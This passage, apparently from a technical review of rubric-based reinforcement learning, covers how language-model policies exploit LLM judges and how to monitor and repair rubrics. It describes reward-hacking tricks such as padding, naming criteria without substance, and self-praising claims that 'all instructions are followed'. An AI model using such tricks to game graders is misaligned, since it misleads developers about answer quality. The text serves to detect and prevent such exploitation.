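The answers written with the rubric are a good target because following visible criteria is much easier than learning them from rewards. On the medical prompts, the panel gave the untrained 7B model a score of 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the score without the rubric never rose above 0.38 during training.

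In all four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap peaked in the middle of training and then levelled off or fell, while the training reward kept rising. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the training reward.

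The gap can't detect an incomplete rubric, since it measures only how well the policy has learned the criteria. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts.

### Monitoring a training run

Each of these checks misses something, so a developer needs several of them.

1. Set aside about 300 prompts for monitoring, and save the original model's answers to them. Keep a separate set for the final test. Rao and Callison-Burch chose their best checkpoint and measured its gain on the same 81 prompts, which tends to exaggerate the gain.
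2. Before training, edit some of the saved answers and see which edits the reward favours. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about as much.
3. Every 20 to 25 steps, and more often at the start, have the training judge and a reference judge grade new answers to the monitoring prompts. Use a reference judge from a different model family, because related judges may share the weaknesses that the policy has learned to exploit.
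4. Plot a curve for each criterion. If every prompt has its own rubric, group the criteria by type, and keep presence and absence criteria apart. A total can rise while the policy breaks more and more prohibitions.
5. Have judges compare the new answers with the saved ones without seeing the rubric, showing each pair in both orders. Use at least two model families, and have people check a sample. In the science runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it in 90.3%, so either judge alone would have given a confident and perhaps wrong result.
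6. Record the length of the answers, the number of factual claims, the number of false claims and the share of claims that are false. Investigate a sharp change in length in either direction.
7. Calculate the self-internalization gap at each checkpoint. If the reference judge is too expensive to use every time, a fall in the gap shows when to run it.
8. Read answers from early and late in training side by side. Wang and colleagues built an agent that does this, guessing what the shortcut might be and counting how often it appears. Its best version located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average, without access to the separate scores. Two simpler monitors that read each step in isolation missed three of the six cases.

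In the curves from step 3, the important sign is the reference judge's score starting to fall while the training judge's score keeps rising. *Rubric Dropout* explains that a reference judge that is always too strict lowers its whole curve by a constant amount, which can't produce this pattern. In that paper's medical run, which trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the score from the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising, to 72%. The test isn't perfect, since a reference judge's errors could also change as the policy's style changes, which is another reason to have people read some of the answers.

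The developer should fix a stopping rule before training begins, so that a rising reward doesn't influence the choice. A reasonable rule is to stop if the reference judge's score stays below its peak for three checkpoints in a row while the training reward rises, or if judges without the rubric clearly prefer the original model. With 300 prompts, chance can move an even split by about 6 percentage points, so a share below 44% for the trained policy is a clear loss. The developer then keeps the checkpoint with the highest reference score among those that did not lose that comparison. In the *Rubric Dropout* run, with a checkpoint every 20 steps and a steady decline after the peak, the first condition would have ended training at about step 300 instead of step 600. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, only the second condition would have stopped training, because the judge's scores and the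 panel's rose together.

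## Changing the rubric or the training to reduce exploitation

A stopping rule ends a run before exploitation does much damage, but it doesn't remove the cause. Developers can also repair the rubric before training, change how its criteria work together, or change which criteria count as training proceeds.

### Attacking the rubric before the policy does

In the Suez example, "I don't know" met all three criteria without answering the question. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, in which a language model attacks a rubric to find such answers before training, then repairs the rubric.

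1. The model writes a first rubric from the prompt alone.
2. Acting as an attacker, it writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and it names the defect.
3. The training judge grades this answer. The attack succeeds only if the answer earns the full reward.
4. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the defect is real and does substantial harm.
5. The model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this defect and similar ones. The training judge must now fail the answer on at least one criterion, and a reviewer checks that the change left the other valid criteria intact.
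6. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change.

For the Suez rubric, the attacker could submit the refusal, and the repair might be to add the criterion "States the year in which the canal opened". In an example from Yang and colleagues, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The answer earns full marks because the first rubric checks only the capital.

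The rubrics were tested on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers. The repaired rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the first drafts and 74.0% for the best rival method. The repairs barely lengthened the rubrics, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on JudgeBench, so the improvement came from better criteria.

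Having the attacker write out a deliberately flawed answer was essential. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad. The benefit of repair also depends on the quality of the initial rubric. On JudgeBench, repair added 11.5 points to rubrics from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite but only 0.9 to those from the stronger GLM-5.1.

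Yang and colleagues then trained three small policies on 2,000 user queries, again with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The table shows win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following.

| Policy | Before training | First-draft rubrics | Best rival method | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
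| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

For the strongest policy, repair improves on the first drafts by less than a point. The evidence that repair reduces exploitation is indirect. The gains remain after correcting for length, and the policies also improved on HealthBench-Hard, which uses physicians' criteria that were not used in training. Yang and colleagues did not track a reference judge's scores against the training judge's, so their results don't show how much exploitation remained.

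This method requires several rounds of model calls for every prompt, done once before training. One model fills every role except the training judge, so any defect it can't recognise will go unrepaired, and a wrong judgment about quality can add a bad criterion to the rubric.

### Adding a criterion for a known trick

Developers can write a criterion against a trick they have already seen. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. In early runs, the model learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving high scores. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric. One forbids oddities such as long self-evaluation, and the other requires a complete answer whose last sentence isn't cut off.

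These criteria have an unusually large effect in that system because the reward is 1 if the answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. An answer that praises itself therefore gets 0 if the judge notices the self-praise. In a weighted sum of ten equal criteria, self-praise would lose only a tenth of the maximum reward, and the answer would still score higher overall if the self-praise earned it undeserved credit on two other criteria.

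He and colleagues report that the two criteria fully solved the problem, but they base this on reading sample answers. Without the criteria, the odd claims and overlong answers came back. They also fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts, which made it harder to fool and raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect. The complete procedure raised the share of answers that met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%, but they don't report how much the two criteria contributed.

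In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Qwen3-4B's score on physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0 during medical training. In a controlled test, the researchers added one criterion to every rubric: the answer must address what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With this change, the score on the physicians' criteria averaged 34.2 over three training runs instead of 26.0, and the score on the detailed criteria did not fall (33.7 compared with 32.1). The researchers point out that the new criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria check, so some of this gain was to be expected.

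The criterion seems to work mainly as a penalty on padding. The training judge failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers on it. That share rose to 81.7% after the researchers added rubric terms to the answers, but only to 57.1% after they deleted the key sentence. A stronger judge found about half of the failing verdicts on the original answers unwarranted. Even a badly graded criterion can evidently help if it penalizes something the rest of the rubric rewards.

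Each added criterion costs one more verdict per answer. The main limitation is that somebody has to notice the trick first.

### Making cheap criteria pay less

Under a weighted sum, the amount a criterion adds to the reward doesn't depend on how hard it is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that this makes the easiest criteria the rational target. For example, deciding correctly whether a patient needs emergency care may carry the same weight as a reminder to drink water. The reminder takes one sentence, while the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model doesn't reliably have, so maximising expected reward gives the policy no incentive to improve the decision. The researchers present this as an argument about the incentives the reward creates, not as a proof that training will lead a policy to favour the easy criteria.

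One remedy is a protocol-level rubric. Before training, a language model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for a prompt into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. For an urgent medical question, the stages are ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. The model rewrites each group as one paragraph, ending with a failure clause naming something that voids the whole group, such as advice that delays urgent care. The judge gives each group a single yes or no, and the group carries the combined weight of its criteria.

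Grouping changes which improvement pays best. If the policy meets the criteria independently of one another, a small rise in its chance of meeting one of them increases the expected reward by

rise × group's share of the total weight × chance of meeting all the other criteria in the group

Suppose a rubric has two equally weighted groups of three criteria, and scores are multiplied within each group. In one group, the policy makes the right decision 20% of the time and meets each of the two easy criteria 90% of the time. Raising the chance of the right decision by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.041, to the expected reward. The same improvement on an easy criterion adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.009, which is 4.5 times less. Under a weighted sum with equal weights, either improvement would add about 0.017. The drawback of multiplying is that when the policy does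 poorly on every criterion in a group, improving any one of them adds little.

Failure clauses cover faults that no criterion mentions. For example, the ordinary medical rubrics didn't forbid a needless high-risk test, so recommending one didn't lower the score. A policy can make up for an ordinary deduction by adding more content, but once a failure clause applies to a group of criteria, nothing else in the group can restore the group's credit.

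To check these incentives without training a model, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | Protocol-level rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an extra item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
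| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

With a weighted sum, deleting an answer's most important advice and naming one more item raises its score by about 6 points. Grouping the same criteria removes the reward for naming items, and the failure clauses heavily penalize the needless test. Even the protocol-level rubric deducts only 2.2 points for the deleted advice, perhaps because many of these answers had already failed that group and could not lose more points there.

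Qwen3-4B scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria after training with protocol-level rubrics, compared with 26.0 after training with a weighted sum. It also scored higher on the detailed criteria, at 35.0 compared with 32.1. For Qwen3-8B, the scores on the physicians' criteria were 45.8 and 29.5. Both models still did worse than before training, when Qwen3-4B scored 54.1 and Qwen3-8B scored 62.5. The protocol-level reward still adds up across groups, so extra material still increases it. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 9,800 characters with protocol-level rubrics, compared with 3,000 before training and 11,700 with the weighted sum.

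It isn't clear that medical rubrics need a method this complex. Asking the judge for one overall rating of the original list did about as well for the smaller policy and slightly better for the larger one, which scored 47.6. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The rewritten groups had a clearer advantage in science, where they recovered 7.5 points on a similar measure, while neither plain grouping nor an overall rating recovered more than 3.2.

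The best result on the physicians' criteria, 66.3, came from training without a rubric reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate answers supplied with the dataset, each the best of six by rubric score. The model's overall HealthBench score was 35.1, about the same as the 34.7 with protocol-level rubrics. However, imitation lowered its GPQA-Diamond accuracy by 5.1 points, while training on protocol-level rubrics raised it by 2.8. Rubrics may sometimes be more useful for selecting examples than for rewarding answers, at least when good examples exist and the developer can accept worse performance on other tasks.

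### Dropping part of the rubric at each step

A fixed rubric rewards the same things at every training step. Once a policy finds a template that satisfies "well organised", it can earn that credit on every prompt with a similar criterion. To counter this, *Rubric Dropout* tests leaving a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, always keeping at least three. The judge still grades the full rubric, so the method needs no extra judge calls and changes only one line of the reward code.

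All the answers in a group must be graded on the same reduced rubric, so that identical answers get equal rewards. Suppose two identical answers meet the first two of four criteria and fail the others. If one were graded on the first two criteria and the other on the last two, they would earn rewards of 1 and 0, and GRPO would give them advantages of +1 and −1.

On average, dropping criteria shrinks every answer's lead over its group by the same proportion, which has no lasting effect because GRPO rescales the rewards. But dropout also adds noise, and it adds more when a lead depends on a single criterion. If one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four, then at a 50% dropout rate the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The second answer's lead has the same mean but a standard deviation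 of 1. A policy learns more slowly from a noisy reward, so dropout should slow the learning of single-criterion shortcuts more than it slows broad improvements. The researchers offer this as a motivation, not as an established mechanism.

Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates, because any copy that remains still rewards the same behaviour. If a rubric contains three copies of a requirement and each is dropped independently with a probability of 50%, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. On a small sample of science prompts, independently removing half the criteria reduced the variation in reward within a group by only about 20%. Block Dropout groups similar criteria into a block and drops them together, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. It identifies similar criteria by comparing their text, which is only a rough guide to how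 strongly their scores are correlated.

The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge, graded the policies on HealthBench-Hard after medical training and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, after science training. The table shows the reference judge's average scores between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy | HealthBench-Hard: no dropout | 30% | 50% | ResearchQA: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
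|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Undeserved credit fell too. At step 600 of the 8B science runs, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed but the reference judge rejected was 43.4% without dropout and 34.7% with a 50% dropout rate. Too much dropout hurts performance, though. In the medical runs, the 8B policy scored half a point lower with a 60% rate than with no dropout. It scored 1.2 points lower when weight was concentrated on the criteria that currently separate answers, as POW3R does.

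Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the 8B policy trained without dropout fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, while the two policies trained with dropout fell 18.0 and 16.4 points. The peaks were closer, at 67.5 without dropout and 69.4 and 69.8 with it. The 7-point gain in the table therefore applies to a developer who trains well past the peak. A developer who keeps the best checkpoint would gain about 2 points on ResearchQA and almost nothing on HealthBench-Hard.

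The HealthBench-Hard gains may also be due to chance. The researchers repeated the 4B medical run at the 50% rate, and the second policy scored 23.1, compared with 26.2 for the first and 23.2 without dropout. The 3.1-point difference between two runs of the same method is larger than any gain in that half of the table. The ResearchQA gains of 5 to 7 points are more convincing, although each comes from a single run. Block Dropout beat independent dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons, but the largest margin comes from the same repeated setting, where independent dropout scored higher in an earlier pair of runs.

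Random dropout also removes absence criteria as often as any others. If a rubric has only one criterion against false claims, a 50% dropout rate means they go unpenalized on about half the training steps. The researchers suggest exempting essential criteria from dropout but have not tested this.

### Revising the rubric as the policy changes

A developer can also update the rubric during training in response to the policy's current behaviour. Online rubric elicitation, a method from 2025, adds criteria by comparing the policy's current answers with reference answers. DR Tulu, the research agent from the same year, was also trained on rubrics that changed with the policy. Yang and colleagues object that such methods respond only to behaviour that has already appeared in training, whereas their attacker can find a weakness in advance. However, examining a policy's answers avoids having to guess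 what that policy will do, as an attacker must.

If a model repeatedly rewrites the rubric after reading the policy's answers, the criteria may gradually drift toward whatever the policy already writes. The reward would then rise without the answers improving. Changing the rubric also means that rewards from different stages of training can't be compared, so a developer needs to monitor the run with a fixed copy of the original rubric.

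Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric has several guards against drift. It revises the rubric only between stages of training, and a revision may clarify a criterion's wording but not change what the original rubric required. In their stent example, "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location", so an answer no longer earns credit for noting that guidelines differ between regions. A revision takes effect only if it brings verdicts on held-out answers closer to those of a reference panel and passes a separate review of its meaning. MetaRubric also shifts weight towards criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that stop an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one.

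MetaRubric also changes the grading. For each criterion, the judge separately scores whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so an answer that lacks the required content should get no credit for sounding right.

With Qwen3-4B, MetaRubric raised the accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard to 13.0, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO and 8.8 before training. On PubMedQA, where the answers are yes, no or maybe, accuracy was 78.4% compared with 72.4%. Keeping the rubric's original wording and weights throughout lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 3.2 points, and removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.2, so revising the rubric seems to matter more. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, reached 13.3 on HealthBench-Hard without MetaRubric, and each result comes from a single training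 run.

By the end of training, MetaRubric had revised 45% of the HealthBench criteria. Fan and Yoon then trained a new policy on the final rubric alone, and it scored only 9.0, less than ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. They conclude that the sequence of revisions matters, since criteria that suit a late policy's errors may not suit an early policy. That is plausible, but the low score could also mean that the rubric had drifted. MetaRubric probably also needs the most resources of these remedies, because it requires the reference panel, three scores per criterion and a second version of each prompt with one fact changed.

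### Matching the remedy to the fault

Judge error, omissions and redundancy need different remedies.

| Fault | Remedies that act on it directly |
|---|---|
| The judge gives undeserved credit | A fine-tuned judge, program checks, evidence checks, clearer wording |
| The rubric omits something important | Adversarial repair, added criteria, failure clauses, online elicitation |
| Several criteria reward the same thing | Block Dropout, correlation-aware weights |

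Fixing one fault may not fix another. The program checks and restricted judge inputs that Yu and colleagues use make verdicts more accurate, but they can't add a missing criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger judge sharply reduced undeserved credit, yet judges without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers. Protocol-level rubrics mainly stop easy criteria from making up for hard ones. They don't remove hidden weights, because a group with three copies of a requirement still carries the weight of all three. Block Dropout doesn't remove them either, because whenever it keeps a block, every copy in that block counts.

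Few experiments test remedies both separately and together. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has the clearest example. Used alone, protocol-level rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's score on the physicians' criteria by 10.8 points, and the added criterion raised it by 8.2. Together they raised it by 17.1 points, to 43.1, which is close to the sum of the separate gains.

The same study combined protocol-level rubrics with GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference copy of the policy, which its main runs left out. With a moderate penalty, the policy scored 48.0 on the physicians' criteria and 30.5 on the detailed ones, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for a weighted sum with the same penalty. With protocol-level rubrics and a stronger penalty, it scored 53.6 and 28.4, close to the untrained model's 54.1 and 26.6, so the penalty preserves the first score largely by limiting how much the policy learns.

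None of these papers tests Rubric Dropout together with adversarial repair or protocol-level rubrics. Repair and dropout should be compatible, since repair changes the rubric before training and dropout then samples from it. Dropout fits protocol-level rubrics less well because they have only two to five groups, so a rule that keeps at least three would leave little or nothing to drop.
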